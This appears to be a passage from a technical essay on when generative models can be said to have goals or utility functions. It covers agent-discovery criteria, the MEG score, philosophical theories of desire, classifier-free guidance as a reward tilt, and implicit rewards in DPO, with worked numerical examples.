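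*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) describes a case that compression may get wrong. If a rock happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe, its behaviour is optimal for reducing the flow of water, so a method based only on what a system actually does may classify the rock as an agent with that aim. The paper adds that when a system makes only a single two-way choice, compression can't make the description any shorter.

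Neural networks raise another objection, because a concise function can leave out the outcomes we want to predict. For each layer of a language model, take the squared difference between the layer's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) and the correct values, computed from the layer below using the network's weights. Add these up over all the layers. The total is zero exactly when every activation has its correct value, so running the network minimises it. Given the weights, this function takes a line or two to write down, and it describes the computation perfectly. But it is equally low whether the model writes a miser's lines or a philanthropist's, and it contains nothing about money. A function over weights and activations can thus compress what the network does, but to predict what the characters in its text would try to bring about, we need a function over those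 outcomes.

### Changing the consequences

Unlike an agent, the rock would stay the same if the pipe were wider. Kenton and colleagues use this difference to define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. For example, a firm that sets a price to maximise profit would set a different one if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

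Their worked example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. There is ice on the floor, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose only 75% of the time and slips to the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. If the mouse goes right, it finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70%. An experimenter can now change the ice, the cheese or both, and give the mouse enough trials to find out:

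| Mouse ends up where it aimed | Cheese is on the right | Finds cheese going right | Finds cheese going left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 90% | 70% | 30% |
| 75% | 10% | 30% | 70% |
| 25% | 90% | 30% | 70% |
| 25% | 10% | 70% | 30% |

A mouse that is after the cheese should go left if only one changes, and right if both do. A mouse with a habit of going right will go right in all four cases. The two mice behave identically in the original setting, so no amount of watching them there would distinguish them.

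The criterion has an odd consequence for systems that have stopped learning. Kenton and colleagues point out that most systems trained by reinforcement learning would change their policy only if retrained. By their definition, the training process is an agent, but the finished policy in general is not, however skilfully it plays a game. They regard this as an insight, since simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. Still, someone facing the finished policy would want to know what it will bring about, and the definition treats it as a non-agent, like the rock.

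Language models, however, can learn from examples in a prompt without any change to their weights, as Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) stress in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*. An experimenter can therefore tell a language model that its choices will have new consequences and see whether it chooses differently. Stable Diffusion offers much less scope for such a test. If someone showed its output on a screen that reversed all the colours, it would keep producing the same images.

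### Scoring goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues take up Dennett's idea of predictive usefulness and give it a numerical scale, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. They start with a utility function $U$ and ask what behaviour it predicts at each level of competence. For each level of expected utility that an agent could reach, they take the most random policy that reaches it, so as to assume as little as possible. For a single decision, this policy chooses option $d$ in situation $s$ with a probability proportional to $e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid d,s]}$. The number $\beta$ measures competence: at 0 the choice is random, at high values it is nearly always the best one, and at negative values it favours the worse options. MEG is the accuracy of the best such prediction, minus the accuracy of random guessing:

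$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi'}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log \pi'(D \mid \mathrm{Pa}_D) - \log\frac{1}{|\mathrm{dom}(D)|}\right)\right].$$

Here $\pi$ is the system's actual policy, $\pi'$ ranges over the predicted policies, $D$ over the decisions, $\mathrm{Pa}_D$ is what the system observes before a decision, and $|\mathrm{dom}(D)|$ is the number of options.

Suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is to the left or the right, and goes toward it 80% of the time. The best prediction of its choice has an average log-probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin flip, so the mouse's MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always goes toward the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a two-way choice, and one that moves at random scores 0. Doubling the utility function doesn't change the score, because halving $\beta$ compensates. A system always scores 0 with respect to something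 it can't affect, so a barometer scores 0 with respect to rain even if it predicts rain perfectly.

The score also depends on how hard a goal is to reach. In a grid world with a cliff and a gusty wind, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target from one square to as many as four and scored the best policy for each size. The score with respect to the target fell as the target grew. More policies succeed when the target is large, so success is weaker evidence that a policy is directed at it.

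MEG also wrongly gives a score of 0.69 to a mouse that always runs *away* from the cheese, because a negative $\beta$ predicts its behavior perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues suggest fixing this by giving negative scores to policies that do worse than random. A more serious limitation is that every deterministic policy gets the maximum score with respect to its own actions if the utility function can be complicated enough. The researchers therefore say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward the text it outputs would tell us little. The same applies to the 2022 claim about Stable Diffusion, which treated the model's output images as the outcomes. Two nearly identical policies can also get very different scores if one different action at the start leads them into different parts of the environment.

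*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) raises further problem cases. If there is no cheese in the maze, a mouse searching for cheese and a mouse wandering at random do equally well. MEG is 0 for both, but this is also the highest score available, so it doesn't distinguish them. If the cheese is a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, whether the mouse counts as goal-directed depends on how we model the situation. Adding a second mouse makes goals even harder to infer, because a mouse that moves away from the cheese may be bluffing its rival or may just have a poor sense of smell.

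Their main objection is that a goal can be specified at different levels of detail. A mouse may want a particular piece of cheese or any piece, and may want to eat it now or later. A tennis player may want to win a match, or to win it by a certain margin. They conclude that goal-directedness can't be an objective measure and only indicates how well a formal model fits a system.

The empty maze seems to me a weak objection, because MacDermott and colleagues treat the score as the evidence that a set of variables provides, and an empty maze provides none. The problem of specification is a stronger objection. An experimenter can rule out some candidate goals by swapping one cheese for another, but others will always remain. The attribution can still be useful if the remaining candidates imply the same behavior in the cases we need to predict.

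### Looking inside

The criteria so far concern behaviour. Another approach requires an internal state that represents an outcome and causes action toward it. A navigation program clearly meets this requirement because it stores a destination, and if someone edits the stored address, all its later instructions lead to the new place. The edit shows that the stored address causes the instructions, which a correlation between them would not show.

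Finding a representation in a model is easier than finding a goal. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a language model trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Researchers trained small classifiers to read the state of each square from the model's activations, with an error rate of 1.7%. This is good evidence that the model represents the current board, but it doesn't show that the model represents how the board should end up.

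Even an internal state that represents an outcome and brings it about may not be a desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Desire* (2009) reports an example from the philosopher Dennis Stampe. A nervous tennis player believes that serving in a certain way will cause a double fault, and the belief makes her serve that way. Her belief represents a double fault and causes one, but she doesn't want one. Some philosophers answer that a desire must have the *function* of producing the action, and her belief doesn't have that function.

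Rajcic and Søgaard also discuss an attempt to detect goal-directedness in general by training classifiers on a network's activations. The classifiers learned to distinguish networks trained with sparse loss functions from those trained with dense ones. This method is only as reliable as its assumption that sparse training corresponds to goal-directedness. It also faces the problem of specification, because a classifier would need to distinguish wanting to win from wanting to win by a margin.

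### What philosophers require of a desire

These criteria correspond roughly to older disagreements about desire. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the most widely held theory is that to desire something is to be disposed to act to bring it about. The simplest version is too broad, because it implies that a woman who tends to stutter desires to stutter. A common refinement is that a desire disposes someone to take *whatever* actions they believe will bring about the result. If Janet wants a mango, she is disposed to look in the fridge, go to the shop or ask a friend. This refinement is useful for prediction, because a desire that leads to one kind of action should also lead to others.

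Interpretationists such as Dennett and Donald Davidson do not require any particular internal state for desire. On their view, a desire belongs to the whole organism, and it exists if the organism's behaviour is complex enough and is best explained by attributing desires. Goldstein and Levinstein apply this view to language models and think instability may be the most serious threat to applying it this way. If a small change in the wording of a question produces very different behaviour, it is hard to see the outputs as different means to the same end.

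They sketch two replies. Each conversation might involve a separate agent with its own desires, so that one wants to win at chess and another to write a poem. Or the varied behaviour might come from a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user. The second reply needs the same safeguard as the pictures of the cat, the dog and the horse. Unless its defenders say in advance which answer would please the user, they can describe any answer as an attempt to please.

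Other philosophers think desire requires more than a disposition to act. Some hold that judging something to be good can also move a person to act, so the disposition alone isn't enough to identify a desire. Functionalists require an internal state that plays most of the roles we associate with desire, which include producing action, directing attention and causing pleasure. Pleasure-based theories hold that wanting something to be true is being disposed to take pleasure in its seeming true. Galen Strawson argues that desire requires consciousness. Carruthers, in *Pleasure and Desire*, distinguishes desires that involve feeling from mere goal states, and holds that pleasure and displeasure play a role in nearly all decision making.

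Timothy Schroeder's theory does not fit neatly into this division. He identifies desires with the mechanisms that drive learning from reward, so a creature unable to move or feel could still have desires.

The stricter theories matter for deciding whether a system can be harmed, which on some views depends on whether its desires go unsatisfied. The less strict theories are usually enough for predicting what a system will do, because a program that reliably steers toward a result will reach it whether or not it enjoys the result.

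### A thermostat and two chess programs

Researchers have long disagreed about whether simple feedback systems are agents, and *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) notes that some authors count even thermostats. Dennett considered the thermostat the simplest artefact that can sustain the intentional stance. Orseau and colleagues explain that it is a borderline case because the rule "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating" and the goal "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally short.

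One type of chess program searches ahead, using the rules of the game to work out where each move could lead. The other is a network with fixed weights that takes a position as input and outputs a move, like the policy network in the Go program AlphaGo.

| Criterion | Thermostat | Searching program | Fixed network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive gain | Little | Large | Large |
| Compression | Close to a tie | Agent | Agent |
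| Adapts to changed consequences | No | Yes, if it receives the new rules | No, until retraining |
| MEG | Maximal toward room temperature | High toward winning | High toward winning |
| Internal state | The setting on the dial, in a minimal sense | A stored definition of winning | Unknown without inspection |

Kenton and colleagues imagine changing a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat would still switch it on when the room is cold, making the room colder. By their definition, the thermostat alone isn't an agent, but the thermostat together with its designers is, because the designers would have built it differently for such a heater. A perfect thermostat's MEG score is 0.69 for each on-or-off decision, and the change doesn't affect that score because the thermostat now makes the worst possible choice every time.

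Attributing a goal to the fixed chess network compresses its description well, because its weights are a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is very short. (This comparison somewhat understates the goal's complexity, since working out which moves lead to a win takes a great deal of computation.) But if someone changes how the knight moves, the searching program will use the new rule at once, while the network will play as if nothing had happened. The two may have played equally well before the change, and "it wants to win" may have predicted both equally well, but afterward it will keep predicting only the searching program's play.

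Even for a program that only compares chess moves, a utility function describes only its choices between those moves. The program can't shut down other software to free up memory, however much that would help it win. Knowing its utility function over chess results doesn't tell us what it would do with options it has never had.

### Four tests

For a generative model, the most useful approach is to ask what an attribution predicts and then check. These cases suggest four tests, and a system can pass some of them while failing others:

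- New prediction: someone specifies the outcomes and the utility function first, and the function then predicts choices that played no part in fitting it. It should do better than chance and better than a simple description of the system's habits.
- Stability under rewording: the system makes the same choice when the wording or the order of the options changes but the outcomes don't.
- Response to changed consequences: when an action starts to lead to a different outcome, and the system has the means to detect this, it switches to whichever action now leads to the preferred one.
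- Influence on other behaviour: a preference measured in one task also affects what the system does in other tasks, including when nobody is asking it to choose.

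## Guidance as a temporary utility term

The 2022 claim about Stable Diffusion concerned the base model, but people rarely see images from an image generator's base model alone. *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector* (Bradley and Nakkiran, 2024) reports that almost all modern text-to-image diffusion models use guidance. Without it, even large models tend to produce images that are incoherent and unfaithful to the prompt. In the ideal case, guidance adds the gradient of a reward to the score. That reward is a better candidate for a utility than the log-density because someone chose it separately from the training data.

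### Deriving the extra term

Suppose a user wants an image with the label $y$, such as "dog", from a model that has learned the distribution $p(x)$ of images of all kinds. By Bayes' rule, the distribution of images with that label is $p(x\mid y) = p(x)\,p(y\mid x)/p(y)$, where $p(y\mid x)$ is the probability that image $x$ has the label. A classifier, a network that recognises what an image shows, can estimate this probability. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and taking the gradient with respect to the image removes $p(y)$, which is the same for every image. At each noise level $t$ this gives

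$$\nabla_x \log p_t(x\mid y) = \nabla_x \log p_t(x) + \nabla_x \log p_t(y\mid x).$$

The base model already supplies the first term on the right. The second is the small change to the image that raises the log-probability of "dog" fastest, which a classifier trained to label noisy images can supply. Adding the two at every step is called classifier guidance.

In theory, a sampler needs only this sum. But when Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, used it with a model trained on ImageNet photographs without labels, the classifier gave the finished images only about a 50% probability of belonging to the intended class, and they didn't look like members of that class to a human eye. Multiplying the classifier's gradient by a constant $w$ greater than 1 raised these probabilities to nearly 100% but made the images less varied. Compared with no guidance,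 a weight of 10 raised precision, a measure of how realistic the samples are, from 0.61 to 0.76, and lowered recall, a measure of how much of the variety of real photographs they cover, from 0.63 to 0.44.

Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, removed the separate classifier. Their training program deletes the label from a random share of the images, so that a single network learns the score both with a label and without one. Rearranging the equation above shows that the difference between these two scores is the classifier's gradient. The guided score is therefore

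$$(1-w)\,\nabla_x \log p_t(x) + w\,\nabla_x \log p_t(x\mid y).$$

With $w=0$ the sampler ignores the label, and with $w=1$ it uses the ordinary score for labelled images. Above 1, it exaggerates whatever distinguishes the labelled images from images in general. (Ho and Salimans, like several later papers, count the weight from the labelled model, so their weight is one less than $w$ here.)

One motive for dropping the classifier was that following its gradient resembles an adversarial attack, in which changes to an image too small for people to notice fool a classifier. Classifier-free guidance avoids this problem. However, Ho and Salimans point out that the difference between two learned scores need not be the gradient of any function, so strictly speaking the guidance may not correspond to any reward function. The base model's score has the same approximation error, and the objection is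 weak here for the same reason.

### The distribution that the weight specifies

Multiplying the gradient of $\log p(y\mid x)$ by $w$ has the same effect as raising $p(y\mid x)$ to the power $w$. The intended result of guidance is thus the tilted distribution

$$p_w(x) = \frac{p(x)\,p(y\mid x)^w}{Z_w},$$

where $Z_w$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one.

This distribution is also the solution to an optimisation problem. Let an agent choose any distribution $q$ over images. It earns the reward $\log p(y\mid x)$ for each image and pays a KL penalty of strength $1/w$ for moving away from the base model:

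$$J(q) = \mathbb{E}_q[\log p(y\mid x)] - \tfrac{1}{w}\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p).$$

Multiplying by $w$ and writing out the KL divergence gives

$$w\,J(q) = \mathbb{E}_q\!\left[\log\frac{p(x)\,p(y\mid x)^w}{q(x)}\right] = \log Z_w - \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_w).$$

A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the unique best choice is $q = p_w$. The same argument works for any reward. Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2024) state in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* that, for a reward $r(x)$ and a penalty of strength $\alpha$, the optimum is the base distribution times $e^{r(x)/\alpha}$, normalised.

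Suppose a model can produce only three images, and generates A 70% of the time, B 25% and C 5%. The probability that an image has the label is 0.1 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.9 for C. With $w=1$, multiplying the two probabilities for each image gives 0.070, 0.125 and 0.045. Dividing these products by their sum, 0.24, gives the second row of the table. With $w=3$, the label probabilities are cubed to 0.001, 0.125 and 0.729 before the multiplication. The last column gives $J$ with a penalty strength of 1/3.

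| Distribution | A | B | C | Average reward | KL from base | $J$ at $w=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | −1.79 | 0 | −1.79 |
| Tilted, $w=1$ | 0.29 | 0.52 | 0.19 | −1.05 | 0.37 | −1.18 |
| Tilted, $w=3$ | 0.01 | 0.46 | 0.53 | −0.40 | 1.49 | −0.89 |
| Always C | 0 | 0 | 1 | −0.11 | 3.00 | −1.10 |

Always producing C earns the highest reward, but the penalty makes it a worse choice than the tilted distribution. A user who wanted C nearly every time could raise the weight to 10, which would give C a probability of about 99%.

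The reward's ranking is reflected in how much guidance changes each frequency. At $w=1$, guidance has multiplied C's frequency by 3.75 and B's by about 2.1, and has cut A's by more than half. But B is still much more common than C, so someone who saw only the guided images could easily conclude that the system prefers B, even though C has the higher reward.

This reward avoids two of the difficulties with the log-density. It doesn't depend on coordinates, because $p(y\mid x)$ is proportional to $p(x\mid y)/p(x)$, and the stretching factor cancels in that ratio. The formula can also be tested. Given the classifier's measured outputs, it predicts that raising $w$ from 1 to 3 multiplies the odds of C against B by $(0.9/0.5)^2$, or 3.24, which an experimenter can check by counting images.

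### Guidance as policy improvement

The strongest evidence that this term can function as a utility comes from systems that take actions. *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator* (Frans, Park and colleagues, 2025) applies guidance to policies, which are models that generate an action $a$ for each state $s$ of an environment. An action's advantage, $A(s,a)$, is the total future reward expected after taking it minus the average expected from that state, if the original policy makes all later choices.

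Their theorem concerns a new policy that reweights the original one, $\hat\pi$:

$$\pi(a\mid s) \propto \hat\pi(a\mid s)\,f(A(s,a)).$$

If $f$ is bounded, never negative and never decreases as the advantage grows, the new policy's expected total reward is at least as high as the original's. In each state, the reweighting favours actions with higher expected returns, so it can't lower the average. By a standard result in reinforcement learning, a policy whose choices are at least as good in every state, judged by the original policy's returns, is at least as good overall. Raising $f$ to a power $w \geq 0$ preserves the conditions, so the theorem covers every guidance weight. It shows only that each weight does at least as well as the original policy, not that a higher weight beats a lower one.

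Frans and colleagues tested this on 17 simulated tasks, including mazes, a ball game and robot-arm manipulation, training only on recorded behaviour. They labelled each recorded action good if its estimated advantage was zero or more and bad otherwise, trained one network with and without these labels, and guided it toward "good". The guided policy had the highest or joint highest average score on 13 of the 17 tasks. On a robot-arm task called square, it scored 50.0, against 15.6 for the better of two baselines. On some other tasks it scored clearly lower than a baseline, for example 75.0 against 98.3 in a large maze. Each task had only four training runs, and results often varied widely between them.

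Another experiment used no advantage estimates. The network learned to imitate recorded actions given a goal that the recording later reached, and guidance amplified the difference between acting with that goal and acting without one. Compared with ordinary imitation, which is a guidance weight of 1, a weight of 3 raised the average success rate on 17 of 24 tasks, lowered it on three and left four unchanged. The rate rose from 4% to 30% in the largest maze for a simple moving point, and from 13% to 37% in a cube-moving task with camera input. On some tasks the gain was larger when one policy chose intermediate goals and another acted to reach them, with guidance on both. This raised success from 23% to 64% in a medium-sized maze for a simulated humanoid.

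Performance generally rose with the guidance weight, but on some tasks it fell after a certain point. The experimenters think the policy had probably moved too far from the recorded data. The theorem assumes exact advantages and exact sampling, and neither holds in practice. In the example of the three images, an error in the reward alone can produce such a peak. If the classifier is wrong about C, which really has only a 20% chance of showing a dog, the true chance that the tilted distribution yields a dog is 21% without guidance, 36% at $w=2$, 34% at $w=3$ and 20% at $w=10$.

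*CFG-Policy* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has since used guidance while a policy is still learning by trial and error. It combines the scores of a frozen policy trained to explore and a second policy that is learning from the task's reward. With one existing learning algorithm, this raised the average task score on a simulated four-legged robot from −24 to 1,425. The exploring policy is switched off for the final evaluation, so it affects what the second policy learns but isn't part of the finished system.

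One result in the first experiment by Frans and colleagues does not follow from their theorem. Their label makes $f$ equal to 1 for good actions and 0 for bad ones, and raising 1 or 0 to any positive power leaves it unchanged, so in theory every positive weight should give the same policy. They acknowledge this, but report that changing the weight could still improve performance, so the guided sampler must have been drawing from a distribution other than the one the theorem predicts.

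### The gap between guidance and exact tilting

*What does guidance do?* (Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues, 2024) analyses almost the same situation. Suppose the data come from two classes that never overlap. The label likelihood is then 1 throughout the desired class, so the tilted distribution is the same for every positive weight. Yet as the weight increases, guided samples crowd toward the part of the desired class furthest from the other class, even though those points have no higher reward than the rest of the class. This could explain why the weight mattered in the experiment with good and bad actions, if the actions furthest from the bad ones tended to be the best.

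The discrepancy arises because the derivation tilts the distribution at each noise level separately. An exact sampler for $p_w$ would need the scores that result from tilting the finished images *first* and adding noise afterwards, and the order matters. *Information-Theoretic Classifier-Free Guidance with Adaptive Schedule Optimization* (2026) gives a short derivation of the difference. In that paper's analysis, exact tilting multiplies the base density of a noisy image $x_t$ by the first expression below, up to a constant, whereas guidance uses the second:

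$$\mathbb{E}\big[p(y\mid x_0)^w \mid x_t\big] \qquad\text{and}\qquad \big(\mathbb{E}\big[p(y\mid x_0)\mid x_t\big]\big)^w.$$

Here $x_0$ is the finished image, and the averages are over the images that the base model could turn $x_t$ into. The two expressions are equal when $w=1$ but generally differ for other weights, because it matters whether the averaging happens before or after raising to a power.

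Suppose that one noisy image is equally likely to become A or C, while another is certain to become B. The average likelihood of the label is 0.5 in both cases. With $w=3$, the logarithms of the two expressions, and the ordinary average of the reward $3\log p(y\mid x_0)$, are as follows:

| Noisy image | Average reward | Value used in guidance | Exact value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Becomes A or C | −3.61 | −2.08 | −1.01 |
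| Becomes B | −2.08 | −2.08 | −2.08 |

Guidance favours neither noisy image. Exact tilting favours the one that could become A or C, while ranking by average reward would favour the one that becomes B. The exact value is higher for the uncertain image because it includes the effect of later steering. The sampler can still be steered from that image toward C, and raising the probability of C from one half to one requires a KL divergence of only about 0.69.

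For a general reward $r$, with the weight included in it, the exact extra term is

$$\nabla_{x_t} \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{r(x_0)} \mid x_t\big].$$

Guidance uses the gradient of a value function, which measures how promising an unfinished sample is, given what it may become. Uehara and colleagues show how to calculate this function backward from the reward of the finished image, one denoising step at a time. They also prove that a sampler draws exactly from the tilted distribution if it weights its steps by this function. However, the function is difficult to estimate. *How to Guide Your Flow* (2026) reports that estimates from a finite number of samples are biased, and that they can vary greatly because a few rare samples with high reward dominate the average.

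Bradley and Nakkiran calculate the gap in a case that can be solved exactly. The data without a label follow a normal distribution with variance 2, and the data with the label follow one with the same mean and variance 1. At a weight of 3, exact tilting gives a variance of 0.50. Guidance gives about 0.39 with the usual noisy sampler and 0.25 with the deterministic one, although the two samplers agree without guidance. An observer who assumed exact tilting and inferred the weight from the samples would get about 4.2 for the first sampler and 7 for the second. In another of their examples, with two separate clusters, the guided samples have a different average from the tilted distribution, so the error isn't only one of strength.

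The gap also occurs outside images and bell curves. *What Exactly Does Guidance Do in Masked Discrete Diffusion Models* (2025) finds it in models that fill in missing symbols, at every guidance weight above that of ordinary conditional sampling, though it is small when the extra guidance is small. However, *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design* (2026) cites a proof that guided sampling recovers the ordinary conditional distribution as the number of dimensions goes to infinity. Exact tilting gives nearly the same distribution if the classes are well separated, so low-dimensional examples may exaggerate the gap.

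*Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (Pfrommer, Yuan et al., 2026) derives an exact formula for what guidance produces in a more realistic setting, where the labelled data form several clusters and the model without labels represents them as one broad distribution. A weight of $w$ moves each cluster $w$ times as far from the overall centre, which exaggerates its distinctive features. It also draws samples toward a single point, the output that the sampler would produce if its starting noise were all zeros. The formula bounds this second effect, and the researchers observed both effects in large image models. The pull toward one point comes from the sampling procedure, but anyone who inferred a utility function from the guided images alone would mistake it for part of what the user asked for.

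Several methods reduce or remove the gap. Bradley and Nakkiran show that the noisy guided sampler is equivalent to alternating between an ordinary denoising step and a step of Langevin dynamics toward a sharpened distribution, which suggests adding more Langevin steps at each noise level. *Conditional Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Gibbs-like Guidance* (2025) starts from an image made with little or no guidance, then repeatedly adds noise and removes it under guidance. McDonald and Bartlett (2026), in *Internal Guidance as a Sampling Method for Tilted Diffusion Models*, found an exact solution for data consisting of lists of +1s and −1s, when the reward is a weighted sum of those values. They change the point at which they evaluate the network, after training it to handle such inputs, and leave its output alone. Their sampler favours high-reward outputs without any extra term in the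 score, so a separate term can't be what makes a system reward-seeking.

For the standard method, the reward usually predicts the direction in which guidance changes the outputs. Predicting the proportions also requires knowing the sampler and the shape of the data.

### Is guidance only a nudge?

The participant who brought up guidance in 2022 also suggested that its small effect on a large dynamical system is a reason not to treat it as a utility function. Without guidance, the base network and its sampling loop would still turn noise into a picture, and they determine nearly everything about how the picture looks.

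The amounts may be small at each step, but they accumulate over the 250 steps that Dhariwal and Nichol used for each ImageNet image. Among the three images, guidance raised C from 5% to 53%. Under exact tilting with a weight of about 6.3, an image with a label likelihood of 0.9 becomes as common as one with a likelihood of 0.1 that the base model generates a million times more often.

The objection is right that the base model limits what guidance can do. An image with zero probability under the base model keeps zero probability under any tilt, whatever its reward. In practice, however, this limit can fail. Chidambaram and colleagues prove that in some cases a large enough guidance weight drives samples out of the range of the data, however small the errors in the learned scores are. Guided samples first swing past the edge of the data, where the network has had little training, and errors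 there can keep them from returning. The reward doesn't explain the distorted images that result.

If a user changes the guidance from "dog" to "cat" but keeps the network and starting noise the same, the output changes as the new reward predicts. Changing the address in a navigation program likewise changes the route, even though the address is tiny compared with the program's maps. The size of the push is therefore the wrong thing to measure.

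Guidance can even make an image generator respond to some extent when the consequences of its output change, as with the screen that reverses all the colours. With classifier guidance, a developer could feed the classifier the reversed image, and the gradient would then push the sampler toward pictures that look right on the screen. But the developer has to set this up, because the sampler does not detect that the screen has changed.

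### Whose preference the term expresses

The user supplies the prompt and often the guidance weight, but the classifier determines what counts as a dog. In the classifier-free version, the network's label-conditioned prediction does this instead. Guidance follows the resulting standard even where it is wrong, so the term expresses the user's preference only as well as that standard captures it.

It would be harder to attribute the preference to the network. In classifier-free guidance, the same network computes both scores, so its weights contain the information about what makes an image doglike. But $w$, a number set outside the network, determines whether sampling makes doglike images more or less likely. With $w=-1$, the tilted distribution in the three-image example gives A, the least doglike image, a probability of about 93%. With $w=0$, it gives the base model's frequencies. The network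 is identical in every case, so none of these rankings is a standing preference of the network.

Attributing a preference to the sampler can still be useful even though the user can remove the guidance term. A navigation program has a destination while someone is using it, and "this sampler is steering toward dogs" is informative in the same way while guidance is on. The description applies to the whole running program, including the reward and the weight, and holds only until the user changes either of them.

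Attributing this reward to the sampler gives no reason to expect it to keep guidance switched on. The reward ranks finished images, and the guidance weight is not part of any image, so even following the reward perfectly would not lead a sampler to protect the weight. The sampler also never chooses between keeping guidance and losing it, just as the chess program only compares moves.

However, the effects of guidance can outlast the guidance term. In *Sample-Efficient Diffusion-based Reinforcement Learning with Critic Guidance*, Ding, Zhong and colleagues (2026) train robot policies by using the gradient of an estimated value to guide the last few denoising steps of each action. They then train the policy to generate the guided actions by itself, and run it on the robot without guidance because the extra computation would slow the robot's reactions. Setting the guidance weight to zero can't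 restore the earlier behaviour, because the training has changed the network.

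## Reward training and reading the reward back

Reward training changes a network's weights, so a tuned network is a better candidate for having preferences of its own than a network under guidance. If it has them, we might be able to work out from the network which outputs it favours. The mathematics of reward training makes this partly possible, but it recovers the reward by comparing the tuned network with another model, and the result depends on which model is used for comparison.

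### Scores from comparisons

Developers rarely have a formula for what people like. They usually show people two outputs for the same prompt, ask which is better, and fit a reward model, a network that gives each output a score. The standard assumption about these comparisons is the Bradley–Terry model, which Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, take as their starting point. The chance that someone prefers output $x_1$ to output $x_2$ is

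$$P(x_1 \succ x_2) = \frac{e^{r(x_1)}}{e^{r(x_1)} + e^{r(x_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x_1) - r(x_2)\big),$$

where $r$ is the score and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. A lead of 1 point gives a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and a lead of 2 points gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until the choices people made are as probable as possible. This is a random utility model, so $r$ is a utility function in a fairly literal sense, but the choosers are people.

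The assumption also makes the scores consistent even when people's preferences are not. Suppose people prefer a cat picture to a dog picture two times in three, the dog to a horse two times in three, and the horse to the cat two times in three. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle, so the best fit gives all three pictures the same score and predicts an even split for every pair. Because a reward model always ranks outputs consistently, if a reward later found in a tuned model is consistent, that consistency may come from the method and not from anyone's preferences.

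### Tuning the denoising steps

The next stage changes the generator so that its outputs earn higher scores, usually with a KL penalty for moving away from the base model. For diffusion models there is an obstacle, because an image can arise along countless denoising paths, and its probability depends on all of them. Uehara and colleagues describe how to avoid the problem by treating each denoising step as a decision. The network supplies the mean of a Gaussian, the sampler draws the next, slightly cleaner image from it, and the probability of that single draw is easy to calculate. Reinforcement learning can then use the policy gradient:

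$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[r(x_0)] = \mathbb{E}\Big[r(x_0) \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)\Big].$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's weights, $x_0$ is the finished image and $x_t$ is the noisy image at step $t$. The training program generates a batch of images, scores them, and makes the steps that led to high scores more probable. It usually subtracts an average score first, so that steps that led to below-average scores become less probable.

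Suppose the network's mean for some value in the image was 0.40 at one step, and the random draw gave 0.43. The update moves the mean toward 0.43 if the finished image scores above average, and away from it if the image scores below average. Any one draw has very little effect on the final score, but over many images the changes due to chance tend to cancel, and the changes that raise the score accumulate.

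If the reward is differentiable, developers can instead pass its gradient back through the denoising steps. Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues (2024) note in *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* that this needs so much memory that developers restrict the weight updates or use only some of the steps.

In the policy gradient, the reward appears only as a number that multiplies an update. The network doesn't receive it as an input, and the trained generator can produce images without computing it.

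### The implicit reward

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) removes the separate reward model. It starts from the optimum of the KL-penalised objective, which is the base distribution $\pi_0$ tilted by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,c) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(x\mid c)}{\pi_0(x\mid c)} + \beta \log Z(c),$$

where $\pi$ is the tuned distribution, $c$ is the prompt and $Z(c)$ is the constant that normalises the probabilities. The first term on the right, the scaled log-ratio of tuned to base probability, is the implicit reward. The second is the same for every output to a given prompt, so it disappears when we subtract one output's reward from another's. Putting this difference into the Bradley–Terry formula gives

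$$P(x_1 \succ x_2) = \sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(x_1\mid c)}{\pi_0(x_1\mid c)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(x_2\mid c)}{\pi_0(x_2\mid c)}\right).$$

DPO adjusts the generator's weights to maximize the probability this formula gives to people's comparisons. Only the difference between the two log-ratios affects the loss, so training can lower both ratios as long as the rejected output's falls further. Rafailov and colleagues found that implicit rewards decline during training, and traced this to the choice of base model.

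We can check the formula on the three images from the section on guidance, whose probabilities of showing a dog are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. Each image's reward is the logarithm of that probability. Suppose reward training with $\beta = 1$ reaches its optimum, which is the same tilted distribution that guidance aims for at $w = 1$.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base probability | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
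| Tuned probability | 0.29 | 0.52 | 0.19 |
| Log-ratio to the base | −0.88 | 0.73 | 1.32 |
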